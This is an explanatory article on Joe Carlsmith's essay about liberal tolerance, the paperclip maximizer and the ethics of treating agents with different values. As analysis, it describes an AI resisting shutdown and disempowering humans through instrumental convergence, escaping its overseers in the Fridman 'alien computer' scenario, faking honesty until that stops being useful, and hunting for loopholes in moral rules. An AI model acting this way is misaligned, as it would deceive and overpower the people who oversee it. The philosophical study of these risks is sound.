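# Joe Carlsmith's "Being nicer than Clippy": liberal tolerance and the paperclip maximizer

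## The essay and the picture of AI risk it answers

*Being nicer than Clippy* is an essay on ethics and artificial intelligence that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith published on 16 January 2024. "Clippy" is a nickname for the paperclip maximizer, an imagined superintelligent AI whose only goal is to turn all matter into paperclips. Carlsmith argues that people at their best differ from Clippy both in what they value, such as joy rather than paperclips, and in how they treat agents with different values. They do not kill those agents and take their things, even when they could. He thinks this part of human ethics should guide how people treat AIs.

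Carlsmith claims only that liberal tolerance will "often" be a more promising guide to the future than trying to put the right values in charge of everything. He does not think this ethic is settled, or that rational agents in general would arrive at it. Near the end, he concedes that agents could respect property, law and democratic procedure in a world without love, beauty or consciousness.

Carlsmith has a doctorate in philosophy from Oxford and wrote the essay while working at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. In late 2025 he left for the AI company Anthropic, to help design the character and constitution of its model Claude. The essay is the sixth of ten in a series on how people, AIs and other agents can live together when they want different things, and on when it is right to seek or share power. Carlsmith (2024) outlines the series in his introduction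 to it, *Otherness and control in the age of AGI* (artificial general intelligence). The first essay is about gentleness towards animals, aliens and AIs, and uses as a cautionary example Timothy Treadwell, who lived among grizzly bears and was eaten by one. In the next four, Carlsmith lays out a way of thinking about AI risk and examines where it leads. In the sixth he looks for a reply in existing moral and political traditions, and in the seventh he asks whether shaping the values of future people is a kind of tyranny.

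### Paperclips, intelligence and power

This picture of AI risk comes mostly from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who did more than almost anyone to popularise the idea that a misaligned AI could kill everybody. Carlsmith explained the reasoning in a lecture at Stanford in October 2024. Of all the ways to arrange the matter in a room, a few are good (happy people, for instance), a few are bad (people in pain), and the vast majority are just stuff. An AI that pushes the world hard in a direction nobody chose with care will probably produce an arrangement of the last kind, for which Yudkowsky uses "paperclips" as a placeholder. Carlsmith calls this a hazy intuition. *Deep atheism and AI risk*, the second essay, points out that it also depends on one's ethics, because anyone who thinks a good world is simply one without suffering should be satisfied with a random arrangement of sand.

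The usual explanation for why a brilliant machine would not notice that paperclips are pointless is the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a mind can combine almost any level of intelligence with almost any goal. For example, a chess program does not decide to help the poor as it gets better at chess. Carlsmith offers a rough mechanism. If a mind has a part that sorts states of affairs into kinds, and that part is connected to its behaviour, then a builder could in principle connect any kind of state to behaviour, and the agent would pursue it. Such an agent could reflect on its values much as moral philosophers do, but Clippy would reflect on whether an oddly bent piece of wire counts as a paperclip. In the fifth essay, Carlsmith quotes Yudkowsky's point that an agent with false beliefs makes bad predictions and finds out, whereas nothing comparable corrects a goal.

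Moral realists, who hold that there are moral facts independent of anyone's psychology, object that if reason gives access to those facts, clever AIs might converge on them, as most people expect aliens to agree with us about arithmetic. Carlsmith doubts this and observes that few realists would bet on it anyway. Most of them allow that an AI could know what is right and not care. That gap between knowing and caring is enough to create the danger, even if moral realism is true.

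The other ingredient is instrumental convergence. Whatever an agent's final goals are, it can usually achieve them better with more resources, more freedom to act and a guarantee against being switched off. Humans could switch an AI off, and they want to use the planet's matter for their own purposes. The AI therefore has a reason to disempower them even if it bears them no malice.

It is fair to ask whether anyone would build an agent like Clippy. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), which draws on the cyberneticist Ross Ashby, presents realistic goal-seeking as keeping many connected variables within tolerable limits, whereas Clippy maximizes a single number. Carlsmith calls "maximize paperclips" an unfortunate cartoon and says that misaligned AIs might instead pursue some messy by-product of their training. In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes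 rejects some people's view that only an agent concerned purely with the distant future state of the universe could invent technologies and improve itself. He points out that humans invent things and also care about following norms. But he takes a weaker version of the view seriously. A purely future-minded agent can cultivate a reputation for honesty and drop it once it is no longer useful, so in open competition one should expect that agent to gain more control over the future. Clippy may therefore resemble the AIs that win that competition, even if AIs don't start out that way.

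### Deep atheism

Carlsmith calls the attitude behind this "deep atheism". Ordinary atheism denies that a good God stands behind nature. The deep atheist also distrusts intelligence, because it only serves whatever goals nature or a training process happened to install. In *Notes on deep atheism* (2025), the scientist and writer Michael Nielsen calls the idea important but the label misleading, since a devout believer in a cruel or chaotic God would count as a deep atheist. His own position, which he calls optimistic cosmism, is that the universe may be indifferent, but small creatures can still understand it and build friendly enclaves, with courts and immune systems to protect them.

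For everyone else to count as a threat, the picture needs a premise beyond distrust of nature and intelligence. Yudkowsky's "fragility of value" supplies it. If one ingredient is left out of human values, such as the dislike of boredom, a future optimised for the rest may be worth nothing. Carlsmith reconstructs the best argument he knows for this premise, a variant of Goodhart's law (the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it). Let U be the values you really hold and V a slightly different set. U and V rank the options people ordinarily face in much the same way. But a superintelligence searches an enormously larger space for the arrangement that scores highest on V, and in that space U and V may no longer be correlated. If they aren't, you can't infer anything about an arrangement's score on U from the fact that it is the best possible by V. You should expect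 it to be worth roughly as much by U as an arrangement picked at random, which is about as little as a world of paperclips.

That argument applies to any agent, human or machine, whose values differ from yours and who acquires unlimited power, so on its face it applies to your neighbour. Carlsmith quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who illustrates how values diverge at the extremes. Utilitarians and religious believers agree that one should give to charity, but taken to its extreme, utilitarianism fills the universe with rats on heroin, while religion has everybody singing hymns inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone. Followed to the end, the reasoning also condemns your best friend, your mother, and even yourself next year, after you have read a book that changed your mind.

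Carlsmith says that Yudkowsky does not hold this view. Yudkowsky trusts human values, at least compared with AIs', and thinks a future without them would be nearly worthless. Carlsmith's complaint is that the premises lead to suspicion of everyone unless something blocks that conclusion. The obvious candidate is the hypothesis that humans would converge on similar values if they reflected enough, but he finds it convenient and so far undefended. He also thinks the argument gets much of its force from assuming that somebody ends up as dictator of the universe. People live peaceably beside neighbours whose ideal universe might horrify them because checks and balances, and their neighbours' limited power, prevent that universe from being imposed. On this reading, a good part of the alignment problem concerns the balance of power, although Carlsmith adds that this is little comfort because AI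 may wreck the existing balance.

Carlsmith's target throughout is what he calls an "abstracted existential narrative", which Yudkowsky's writings often express and other people accept to different degrees. Carlsmith shares a fair amount of it. He describes himself as an atheist and a sceptic about moral realism, and he said in the Stanford lecture that AI risk is at bottom a technical problem. One commenter on his introduction to the series agreed with what it directly argues, but nonetheless disliked an undertone suggesting that niceness and respect for boundaries might be a way to deal with superintelligence. The commenter thought that would be nice, but that no such plan exists.

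### The utilitarian who needs your atoms

Carlsmith first challenges the narrative by comparing Clippy to a total utilitarian, as others had done before him. Total utilitarianism ranks worlds by their total welfare and requires agents to bring about the largest total.

If an agent's entire ethics is a ranking of arrangements of matter and energy, some other use of the atoms in human bodies will almost certainly rank higher, because evolution did not shape those bodies to score well on that ranking. An agent with enough power to make the exchange easily will make it. Clippy would use the atoms for paperclips, and a utilitarian would use them for "hedonium", a hypothetical substance that yields as much pleasure as matter can, perhaps by running on some ideal computer. Unlike Clippy, the utilitarian counts the welfare of the people it replaces, but it still replaces them when hedonium would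 yield more. If the matter and energy that sustain one person support 1 unit of welfare and would support 1,000 as hedonium, the swap raises the total by 999.

The reasoning is the same whatever an agent ranks highest, so giving it a better ranking would not protect anyone. If Yudkowsky's ethics consisted only of a ranking, his own preferred future, which he calls "Fun", would need the same atoms. Carlsmith therefore says that the problem of AIs killing everyone is not really a contest between paperclips and Fun. He limits the charge to utilitarianism "in theory, and given enough power". Actual utilitarians lack the power and, usually, the inclination, and they have strong practical reasons to keep the peace with people who can retaliate. But those reasons don't apply in the case the AI risk story describes, where one agent can do as it likes.

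Threshold deontology may not avoid the problem either. Threshold deontologists accept firm rules against killing but let them give way when the stakes are high enough. On this view, you may not push a man in front of a trolley to save five people, but you may to save some much larger number. Carlsmith says in a footnote that the quantity of hedonium at stake can quickly pass any such number. But trolley cases weigh lives against lives, and a threshold deontologist could insist that only rescuing existing people counts towards the threshold, while creating new pleasure never does. That reply avoids the problem, but it also gives up treating ethics as a ranking of arrangements, which is the conclusion Carlsmith wanted.

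Roger Dearnaley, commenting on Carlsmith's essay, thinks Carlsmith uses the comparison to attack a form of utilitarianism that hardly anybody holds. He argues that a society's "utility" combines the wishes of all its citizens. People strongly wish to do as they please in their own homes so long as they do no significant harm, so personal freedom is part of the total, and a person's opinion should carry special weight in their own back yard. Utilitarianism therefore includes liberalism, at least as one consideration among others. Dearnaley says Carlsmith put the two in conflict only by imagining a utilitarian who consults nobody else.

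This is a good answer to the hedonium argument, because people's wishes to stay alive now count against replacing them. It is a weaker defence of freedom, because a wish counted in a sum can be outweighed by other wishes, while a liberal right is supposed to hold even when the neighbours' combined annoyance outweighs the wish it protects. It also matters whose wishes count. If creating new beings with easily satisfied wishes adds to the total, the old argument for replacing people applies again, with satisfied wishes in place of pleasure. Carlsmith rejects pure preference utilitarianism, the theory closest to Dearnaley's, partly because of the problem of possible people and partly because it would also require satisfying the preferences of sadists and paperclip maximizers. He still keeps something from it, since niceness, in his sense, gives other agents' preferences some weight for their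 own sake.

### Violence, steering and value lock-in

People often describe the danger from AI as machines having "the wrong values". Carlsmith finds two worries in this phrase. The first, about violence, is that AIs will kill everyone, or more broadly will violate basic rights, steal, and overthrow governments by force. The second, about steering, is that AIs will gain power in such a way that their values set the course of civilization instead of human ones, leading to a future worth roughly nothing.

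Either could happen without the other. A superintelligent utilitarian that converted humanity into hedonium would commit all the violence, but a committed hedonist might think the resulting future was excellent. Conversely, AIs might obey every law, prosper, and gradually come to decide the world's future.

Existing morality also treats violence very differently from peaceful competition. It has long given people strong permission to defend themselves against violence. In Carlsmith's example, if five people break into your house to kill you, you may kill all five if you must. But you may not run over five people in the road, even if you will die unless you reach the hospital in time. The difference is that the intruders are aggressors. A group that merely outcompetes you has attacked nobody, and it is much less clear what existing morality permits you to do about it.

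The economist Robin Hanson has used this distinction to challenge people who fear AI. On Carlsmith's reading in the fourth essay, Hanson thinks AIs will come to fill jobs shaped for humans and obey the law for the same reasons humans do, and that human values will drift far from today's even without AI. Carlsmith thinks the claim about law needs more argument, since legal incentives may not bind AIs that hold most of the hard power. The claim about drift troubles him more. Drift bears only on steering, because descendants with strange values need not murder anyone, but it suggests that people who fear how AI would steer the future should also fear how their great-grandchildren would.

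Value lock-in belongs with steering. EA Forum's *Value lock-in* defines it as a state in which the values that determine the long-term future of Earth-originating life "can no longer be altered". The philosopher William MacAskill, quoted in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, argues that AGI makes this a real possibility because artificial agents could in principle live forever with their goals written in. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that rulers today can never be certain of their supporters' loyalty, and that AIs with permanent values would remove this weakness. It also says that advanced AI might let states make agreements that hold indefinitely, even after both sides regret them. Humans could lock in their own values too. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* gives the example of a zealot who uses future technology to make his own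 faith unshakeable.

So lock-in doesn't require killing anyone, and the locked-in values might be entirely human. Lock-in also goes well beyond influence. Parents and schools influence the future, but children still revise what they were taught. Carlsmith makes a similar point about people who want to stop human values from drifting into something worthless. They can try to influence how those values change without fixing today's opinions in place, and they should leave room for moral progress that they would endorse on reflection.

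## The visitor among aliens and the neighbours who love paperclips

Yudkowsky himself gives the first evidence that human ethics contains more than a ranking of arrangements. In 2023, in episode *#368* of the Lex Fridman Podcast, he asked Fridman to imagine waking up inside a computer that belongs to aliens. The aliens move extremely slowly compared with him, and their society has practices he would hate, including something like factory farming. This puts Fridman in the position of a superintelligent AI that is much faster than the humans who run it and wants a different world from theirs.

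Clippy, in that position, would escape and turn the aliens into paperclips. Carlsmith points out that the analogy breaks down here. Yudkowsky grants that Fridman is presumably "nice" and so would not slaughter the aliens on his way out, and Fridman eventually agrees. Yet Fridman could kill them, has different values from theirs, and would very probably prefer some other arrangement of the matter in their bodies, so something else in his ethics must be holding him back.

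Yudkowsky thinks this something is a contingent product of human evolution, which AIs won't have by default. Carlsmith says this may well be right, but asks instead what niceness consists of in those who have it. He answers that nice agents respond directly to what other agents want. On his view, the aliens' desire not to die is in itself a "pro tanto" reason not to kill them, meaning a reason that has some weight but can be outweighed. He adds in a footnote that caring about someone's preferences differs from caring about her welfare. For example, a nice executor gives some weight to a stamp collector's wish to have her albums kept together after her death, even though this can no longer do her any good.

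For Carlsmith, niceness in this sense includes not only refraining from killing other agents but also helping them on their own terms when doing so takes little effort or resources, treating them with dignity, and not enslaving or oppressing them. As a test, he suggests that if aliens discovered they were about to create us, they should not need to fear us the way Yudkowsky fears paperclippers. He also doesn't want us to reform the aliens, and rejects the idea, which he attributes to the AI researcher Nate Soares, that we should "teach the aliens the value of friendship".

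Someone who gives weight to other agents' preferences may be tempted by preference utilitarianism, the view that only preferences count and that one should satisfy everyone's, taken together, as far as possible. Carlsmith rejects the pure theory but feels its appeal. It attracts people who doubt that their own values have any special authority, because it seems to replace their arbitrary will with a compromise among everybody's.

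Possible people are a problem for the theory whether or not their preferences count. If they do, we again have reason to create beings with easily satisfied wishes. If they don't, the theory has trouble explaining why it is wrong to create someone whose every wish we know will go unmet. The theory also implies that if there were enough paperclippers, everyone else would have to spend their lives making paperclips. Similarly, the preferences of enough sadists could outweigh their victim's wish not to suffer. Even a few sadists would give us some reason to torture him, which most people would reject.

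Carlsmith thinks that people discussing AI safety sometimes take this lesson too far. Yudkowsky chose paperclips partly so that his audience wouldn't sympathize with Clippy's goal. He did something similar with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if they cooperate than if they betray each other. In his "true" version, one player wants to save human lives and the other wants paperclips. After enough such examples, people can easily go from refusing to adopt Clippy's preferences to giving them no weight at all, a step that Carlsmith says Yudkowsky doesn't endorse.

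### Child-eaters and peaceful paperclippers

Fridman has an unusually good reason to interfere with Yudkowsky's aliens. When Yudkowsky urges him to think of "world optimization" rather than "world domination", he points to the wars or the farms, and the suffering Fridman could end, not to the aliens' inefficient use of their planet's matter.

He had made a similar choice in *Three Worlds Collide*, a novella he wrote to illustrate points about the nature of morality. In its first part, *The Baby-Eating Aliens (1/8)*, a human crew meets a crystalline species that has given up war and taken up science. A parent may have a hundred children, and the adults eat nearly all of them. The children have full-sized brains and can talk, and they protest and scream as the adults eat them. The species' word for "good" means eating children. The practice began as a way to prevent starvation, but once the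 species had the technology to limit births, it chose to carry on because it had come to regard the sacrifice as the central truth of life.

The novelist Peter Watts remarks in *In Praise of Baby-Eating* that the crew finds it surprisingly hard to explain why eating children is wrong. The aliens' own science fiction illustrates the difficulty, since in some of their stories the heroes must exterminate horrible monsters who don't eat their children. If horror at another species' values were enough to justify an attack, each side would be justified in attacking the other. But the humans can also point to the alien children, who want to live, while the Babyeaters have no such victims to rescue from human parents.

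Carlsmith notes that the humans in the story decide to intervene by force, but also look for ways to save the children while preserving the rest of the aliens' culture. He then removes the victims from Fridman's case by having him wake up among peaceful paperclippers, who use all their resources to make paperclips and whose civilization contains no suffering and very little happiness. Carlsmith finds it very plausible that Fridman should mostly leave them alone. Fridman might escape to another planet, but he shouldn't seize their government and convert their factories to making something more fun, even though he likes fun far more than paperclips.

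The principle behind these verdicts is that you may enter what belongs to others if you must to prevent serious harm or a worse violation inside it, but not merely because you could make better use of what is there. Carlsmith thinks people already reason this way about families and countries. Parents have wide authority over their children but may not torture them, even in private, and some human rights abuses justify crossing a national border. The principle also limits what a rescuer may do, so stopping the aliens' farms would not entitle Fridman to redesign their cities.

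You could ask why only suffering should count as grounds for intervention, when the paperclippers' missing happiness is also a great loss. Carlsmith's account of niceness suggests that it matters whether the aliens want help. The Babyeaters' children are begging for it, whereas the paperclippers want to be left alone, so rescuing them would override their own preferences. This answer won't satisfy anyone who cares only about total welfare, but it explains why the cases feel so different.

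### The neighbours' backyards

Carlsmith's next thought experiment replaces the aliens with neighbours. In a society much like ours, a group of humans who love paperclips has been growing since the sixties. They are kind, cooperative and scrupulously law-abiding, and they mainly want to spend their own money on making paperclips. They fill their backyards and garages with neatly sorted boxes, and the richer ones own warehouses. At this stage they are a minority. Carlsmith compares them with Alicia, who listens to noise music, Maria, who collects stamps, and Jason, who is a Mormon, and asks whether they are importantly different.

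Liberalism divides the world into areas that properly belong to particular people or groups. Carlsmith calls the divisions between these areas boundaries. Property is the standard example, but your body is also yours, and there are limits to the personal demands others may make of you. Some of our preferences are about maintaining these boundaries, such as wanting people not to steal and to make deals only by consent. Others, which he calls meddling preferences, are about what people do within their own areas. Annoyance at a neighbour's paperclips is an example.

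This holds even if the paperclips have no hidden merit. Tolerance that depended on finding something to admire would not protect Jim, another of Carlsmith's neighbours, who watches trashy television in a drunken haze. The commenter Slimepriestess complains that paperclips make alien values look worthless by design, whereas a human could probably find something to admire in whatever an alien mind thought wonderful, as people who dislike death metal can still appreciate the artistry. That is a good reason to be curious about other minds.

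Most axiologies, or ways of ranking whole worlds as better or worse, don't account for boundaries, because a whole world includes everyone's backyard. If more welfare or beauty makes a world better, then welfare and beauty count wherever they occur, and the way Jim spends his evenings makes the world rank lower. An axiology could rank worlds only by how well people respect each other's boundaries, but Carlsmith observes that such axiologies are rare.

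Carlsmith mentions in passing an argument from Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nozick was attacking "patterned" principles of justice, which say that people's shares should follow some formula, such as equality or merit. He starts with whatever distribution the reader thinks is just, then imagines a million basketball fans each happily paying 25 cents to watch Wilt Chamberlain play. Chamberlain ends up with $250,000, which breaks the pattern, although everyone acted freely with money that was theirs by the reader's own standard. To keep the pattern, the state must either stop people from making such payments or keep taking the proceeds away. Somebody who wants every backyard to contain the best possible hobby faces the same choice, because some of the neighbours will go back to noise music if they are free to.

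Defenders of patterns can reply that Nozick assumes the fans were free to dispose of their shares without conditions, but a just share might come with a duty to pay tax on later gains. So he shows that freedom upsets patterns, but not how much freedom ownership should include.

### Clara, Peter and a spool of wire

Respecting people's boundaries can conflict with respecting their preferences, as the economist Amartya Sen proved in 1970 in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*. His example involved two people and a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, but the argument applies equally to paperclips.

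Clara and Peter have one spool of wire, which only one of them can use. Clara dislikes paperclips and would prefer that nobody made any. If somebody must, she would rather do the job herself than have Peter enjoy it. Peter loves paperclips and hates to see wire go unused, but what he would like most is for Clara to discover the pleasure of making them. From best to worst, their rankings are:

- Clara: no clips, Clara makes them, Peter makes them.
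- Peter: Clara makes them, Peter makes them, no clips.

Suppose we want to rank the three outcomes for the two of them together. We follow two rules. Each person decides about his or her own part, and if both prefer one outcome to another, we rank it higher. (Economists call the second rule the Pareto principle.)

1. "No clips" and "Clara makes them" differ only in what Clara does, so Clara decides. No clips is better.
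2. "Peter makes them" and "no clips" differ only in what Peter does, so Peter decides. Peter making them is better.
3. Both of them prefer "Clara makes them" to "Peter makes them", so Clara making them is better.

Together, these rules rank Clara making the clips above Peter making them, Peter making them above no clips, and no clips above Clara making them. The ranking is circular, so whichever outcome we choose, the rules put another above it. Sen proved that if a method of ranking accepts every possible combination of preferences, it cannot always follow the Pareto principle, give even two people a decisive say over one pair of options each, and avoid such circles.

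The circle disappears if we set aside the meddling preferences. Clara's only remaining wish is not to make paperclips herself, so she is indifferent between the other two outcomes. Peter's only remaining wish is to make them himself. Both now prefer "Peter makes them" to "Clara makes them", which reverses the third step. The first two steps still hold, so the ranking puts Peter making the paperclips first, no paperclips second, and Clara making them last.

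This matters for Carlsmith because he groups niceness with boundaries. If niceness means giving weight to everything people want, it favours Clara making the clips, which both of them prefer to the liberal outcome. To get the liberal outcome, a nice agent has to discount wishes about other people's business, much as Carlsmith already refuses to act on the wishes of sadists. As a result, a liberal society will sometimes reach an outcome that everybody involved likes less than some alternative.

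Nozick accepted this consequence. He took Sen's result as evidence that rights remove options before any ranking of outcomes begins, rather than being part of the ranking. Clara's decision rules out her making the paperclips and Peter's rules out leaving the wire alone, so the only remaining outcome is that Peter makes them. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proposed in 1974 that people might waive a right when using it would backfire. Clara could agree to make the paperclips on condition that Peter leaves the wire alone. A liberal can hardly object to a voluntary deal, but once Peter has given up the wire, Clara would rather leave it on the spool, so enforcing the deal would require someone to check what she does in her own garage.

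### Where the boundaries come from

We can set aside meddling preferences only if we know which ones are meddling, and tailcalled, a commenter on Carlsmith's essay, doubts that we can use boundaries to identify them. Parents may not sexually abuse their children, but they may decide what the children eat, send them to school and have doctors vaccinate them, even though all of these acts override a child's control over his or her own body or time. Tailcalled thinks that people distinguish the permitted acts from the forbidden ones by asking which do harm, and calls society's way of deciding what counts as harm "a giant political garbage fire". An AI might be no better at deciding what counts as harm.

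Liberals often decide what to tolerate by judging harm, and Carlsmith's own treatment of the Babyeaters depends on such a judgement. But harm isn't the only consideration. Jim's drinking probably harms him, and most liberals would still leave him alone, because he is an adult and how he spends his evening is up to him. Boundaries determine whose consent matters, and a judgement about harm determines what to do when someone can't consent or has refused. This leaves tailcalled's practical worry in place, because liberals still have to argue about harm like everyone else.

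Tailcalled also points out that an AI devoted to protecting boundaries would give people an incentive to describe whatever they want as a boundary. In housing disputes, for example, residents already object that tall buildings block their sunlight. The grievance is real, but tailcalled thinks that giving in to it has done more harm than good by preventing dense housing. A neighbour of the paperclip lovers could likewise claim that the sight of their boxes intrudes on his home. An AI that wants something badly may also look for the closest thing to it that the rules don't forbid. Carlsmith acknowledges in a footnote that Yudkowsky expects AIs to treat moral constraints this way.

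Tailcalled's most novel objection is that if even very simple agents have boundaries that others must respect, someone could run huge numbers of them. If 100 people share a power supply equally and one of them starts 9,900 minimal agents on a server, each with an equal claim, the agents are entitled to 99 per cent of the electricity. A community could require whoever creates an agent to support it out of their own share, as parents support their children. This would protect the other 99 people, but the new agents would depend on a creator who may have made far more of them than that share can support.

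Another commenter, xpym, replied that liberalism naturally struggles with such conflicts, because it is meant to be the best known way of handling conflicts of interest and values short of war. Xpym argued that a critic must therefore have something better, think that liberalism has stopped working and nothing can replace it, or prefer war. When xpym asked whether tailcalled had something better, tailcalled suggested negotiating so that each party gets as much as possible of what it wants. Babyeaters would go on eating babies while humans lived as humans. For this to work, humans would have to limit their concern about child abuse to human children. Tailcalled admits that the humans in the story don't do this.

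Xpym answered that nobody is in a position to arrange such settlements, and that ideologies with unlimited demands are as popular as ever. The proposed truce is also flawed because its only parties are the humans and the adult Babyeaters, which leaves out the children, who have the most at stake and have made their wishes clear. Under Carlsmith's principle, they at least count. Tailcalled ended up leaning towards a liberal society whose AIs have more limited aims than maximizing liberalism, but was still undecided. Carlsmith could accept much of that, since he describes how agents should treat one another and never proposes that an AI maximize boundaries.

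He also acknowledges that his account leaves much open. He doesn't say when a thing becomes somebody's property, whether wild animals have rights to their territory, or whether a government may tax rich paperclip lovers to help poor people who would rather make staples. These questions affect even the simplest cases, because you can't tell whether a paperclip lover's warehouse is his own business until you know whether he was entitled to all the wire in it.

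Computers could make the line between private and public even harder to maintain. Carlsmith expects that people will eventually be able to create suffering digital minds on their personal computers, and says they may not abuse those minds, just as they may not abuse children in the backyard. Steven Byrnes, commenting on the essay, also expects such minds to become possible and thinks they make a good liberal future harder to imagine. Their abuse could be harder to notice than a child's, because a neighbour may hear a child scream but a computer could run suffering minds silently. To protect them, the authorities might have to inspect the computers where people keep their letters and diaries.

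## If the paperclip lovers lawfully come to own most of the future

When the paperclip lovers are a small minority, their neighbours lose almost nothing by tolerating them. Carlsmith then supposes that they become the most powerful group in the world without doing anything wrong.

Carlsmith supposes that the paperclip lovers are cleverer, more productive and better coordinated than almost everyone else. Their trades are consensual, fully informed and good for both sides, and the rest of humanity is richer, happier and healthier because of them. Their population grows unusually fast, they own a rising share of capital, and they openly win influence over politics and public opinion. Analysts expect that within a few decades they will be more powerful than all other groups combined, just as new technology gives the leading group enormous influence over humanity's future. Carlsmith rules out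 a coup by stipulating that we somehow know they will always respect the law and other people's boundaries. They hide no suffering or slavery in their paperclip piles. Everyone else keeps a backyard that is vast by today's standards, but most of the future's resources go into paperclips.

Carlsmith thinks that turning nearly everything within reach into paperclips would be "a catastrophic waste of potential", but a very different kind of bad outcome from one group killing everyone else and taking their things. Distant galaxies aren't ours, despite talk of humanity's "cosmic endowment", so losing them is more like losing a race to settle empty land than like being invaded. He insists that the land must really be empty, and admits that the comparison has colonial overtones. He still takes disputes over land seriously, because people fight most wars over land and many human and animal lineages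 have died out for lack of it.

### Defending, competing and attacking

Carlsmith separates three things people might do for the sake of joy, beauty and love. They can defend their boundaries and their society's basic rules against aggressors, compete with people who want different things while those rules are secure, or become aggressors themselves. Defence can justify force, but the paperclip lovers have attacked nobody. Their neighbours may compete with them by starting firms, buying land, building faster spaceships and arguing in public that paperclips are a waste, but they may not blow up the warehouses.

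He worries that people who lose sight of these distinctions will treat an ordinary rivalry like a fight against the Nazis. The more differences in values a society accepts as grounds for force, the more it commits itself to violence or uniformity, and most likely to using violence to enforce uniformity.

Legislation is harder to classify. Suppose a parliament foresees this outcome and forbids any group to claim more than half of the unclaimed galaxies. The law is coercive, but it takes nothing that anyone already owns. John Locke held that people may take unowned land by working it if they leave "enough, and as good" for others, a condition that a group claiming almost every galaxy would struggle to meet. Nozick required only that nobody end up worse off than if the thing had stayed unowned. The paperclip lovers could easily pass that test, because they have made everyone richer. Carlsmith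 sets aside the question of why the existing political order lets them win, so he doesn't say whether such a cap would be fair competition or a form of theft. The answer matters because such a law is the obvious response for a worried majority.

### Twenty billion galaxies

Carlsmith cites the philosopher Toby Ord's figure of roughly 20 billion galaxies for the size of what is at stake. He doesn't say how many the paperclip lovers would leave to others. Suppose, purely for illustration, that everyone else keeps 1 per cent, or 200 million galaxies, and that paperclips are worth nothing.

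If value grows in proportion to the number of galaxies, 99 per cent of it is lost. But perhaps value grows with the logarithm of that number, so that each tenfold increase adds the same amount. Then going from 200 million galaxies to 20 billion adds only as much as going from one galaxy to a hundred, and the share of value that survives is

log(200 million) / log(20 billion) = 8.3 / 10.3 ≈ 81 per cent.

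The exact figure means little, because it depends on the formula giving a single galaxy a value of zero. Counting stars instead, at 100 billion to a galaxy, would raise the share to about 91 per cent. The gap between 1 and 81 per cent comes from a disagreement about whether the billionth flourishing galaxy adds as much value as the first. A total utilitarian says it does. Someone who mainly wants people to have long, free and interesting lives may think 200 million galaxies are ample room for that.

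This disagreement also affects how tempting it is to attack. Suppose the neighbours could try to seize all 20 billion galaxies, but would be left with one galaxy if they failed. The gamble is worth taking on the proportional view if the chance of success is above 1 per cent, and on the logarithmic view only if it is above 81 per cent. So people who care most about filling the universe with good things have the strongest motive to start a war over it. Carlsmith cares a great deal about the galaxies and still rules out the attack. He can do this only because he doesn't treat ethics as just a ranking of outcomes.

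### Two doubts about the case

Q Home, commenting on Carlsmith's essay, asks how consensual the trades were if everyone could predict the result and other groups rejected it. To Q Home this looks like coercion. That seems the wrong word, because a farmer who sells a field to a paperclip lover is better off and knows it, and nobody has threatened him. But refusing would change nothing, because somebody else would sell. If every farmer reasons this way, together they may sell a future that most of them wanted to keep, and people who never sold anything will lose it too. The objection does show that a series of fair trades can add up to an outcome that people have good reason to complain about, and this gives the parliament a better argument for its cap.

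Q Home also distrusts values that demand unlimited resources, and is comfortable restraining the people who hold them. But Q Home concedes that a more sympathetic group might have such values, such as people who want ever more computers to calculate Busy Beaver numbers (a mathematical sequence that grows faster than any sequence a computer program can calculate). Total utilitarians also want unlimited resources. Anyone who would restrain the paperclip lovers for this reason alone would have to restrain these groups as well.

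Another commenter, oligo, asks why human paperclip lovers seem so unthreatening, and suspects that we implicitly imagine them as otherwise ordinary people. They would argue online about brands of paperclip, split into sects that despise each other, admire their heroes, and still care somewhat about friends, sex and comfort. Their values would also change over time. Oligo guesses that even if the Nazis had conquered the world, their descendants would eventually have looked back in horror, and that a passion for paperclips wouldn't last for ever either.

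This probably explains much of the case's appeal, but oligo limits the Nazi example to twentieth-century technology. The technology that would let the paperclip lovers settle other galaxies might also let them lock in their values. Carlsmith makes stipulations about their conduct, but he never says that their children could change their minds about paperclips. If the children can, the waste is much less certain, because settling billions of galaxies would take a very long time and each generation could choose to make something else.

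### How easily a future falls short

A future full of paperclips would be an obvious waste, but MacAskill (2025) argues that even a future that looks good could fall far short of the best one available. He makes this argument in *Better Futures*, a series of essays written partly with the researcher Fin Moorhouse. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* compares two ways of improving the future: making civilization more likely to survive, and making the future better if it does. According to the series, the second leaves more room for improvement. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that only a narrow range of futures would count as near-best, or "eutopia". If the range were wide, we might reach one without trying.

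One reason is that the value of a future may be the product of several factors rather than their sum. Suppose there are five, including how well people treat digital minds and how much of space they settle. A civilization that achieves 70 per cent on each gets only 17 per cent of the possible value, and one that scores zero on any factor gets nothing. How much this matters depends on which moral views are "fussy", the series' term for being demanding about what counts as near-best. In the galaxy example, the proportional view is much fussier than the logarithmic one.

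A future that achieves only a small fraction of the best possible value may still be very good. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse says it would be a mistake to picture such futures as barren or hollow. Our own world with all the harm and pain removed might achieve only a tiny fraction of the value of a great future. Likewise, the neighbours with their 200 million galaxies could have wonderful lives even if, on the proportional view, the future had lost nearly all of its possible value.

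A narrow target may not be hard to hit if people aim at it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), also by Moorhouse and MacAskill, points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce an aeroplane, but aeroplanes are common because engineers aimed at flight. So it matters whether people will aim at the good and agree on what it is. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* gives reasons for doubt. Even two hedonistic utilitarians may disagree about which experience is best, and if there are no moral facts, we have little reason to expect different ways of reflecting to reach the same conclusions. Evolutionary pressures, catchy but false ideas, or early decisions that bind later generations could also prevent agreement.

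Trade might then achieve some of what agreement cannot. Suppose two groups own 100 million galaxies each, and one values galaxies logarithmically while the other values them in proportion to their number. If the first sells half of its galaxies to the second, it loses less than 4 per cent of what it values, while the second gains 50 per cent. In return, the second group could offer things such as security or help at home. A minority that cares about the good on a large scale could in this way buy much more of the universe than it started with.

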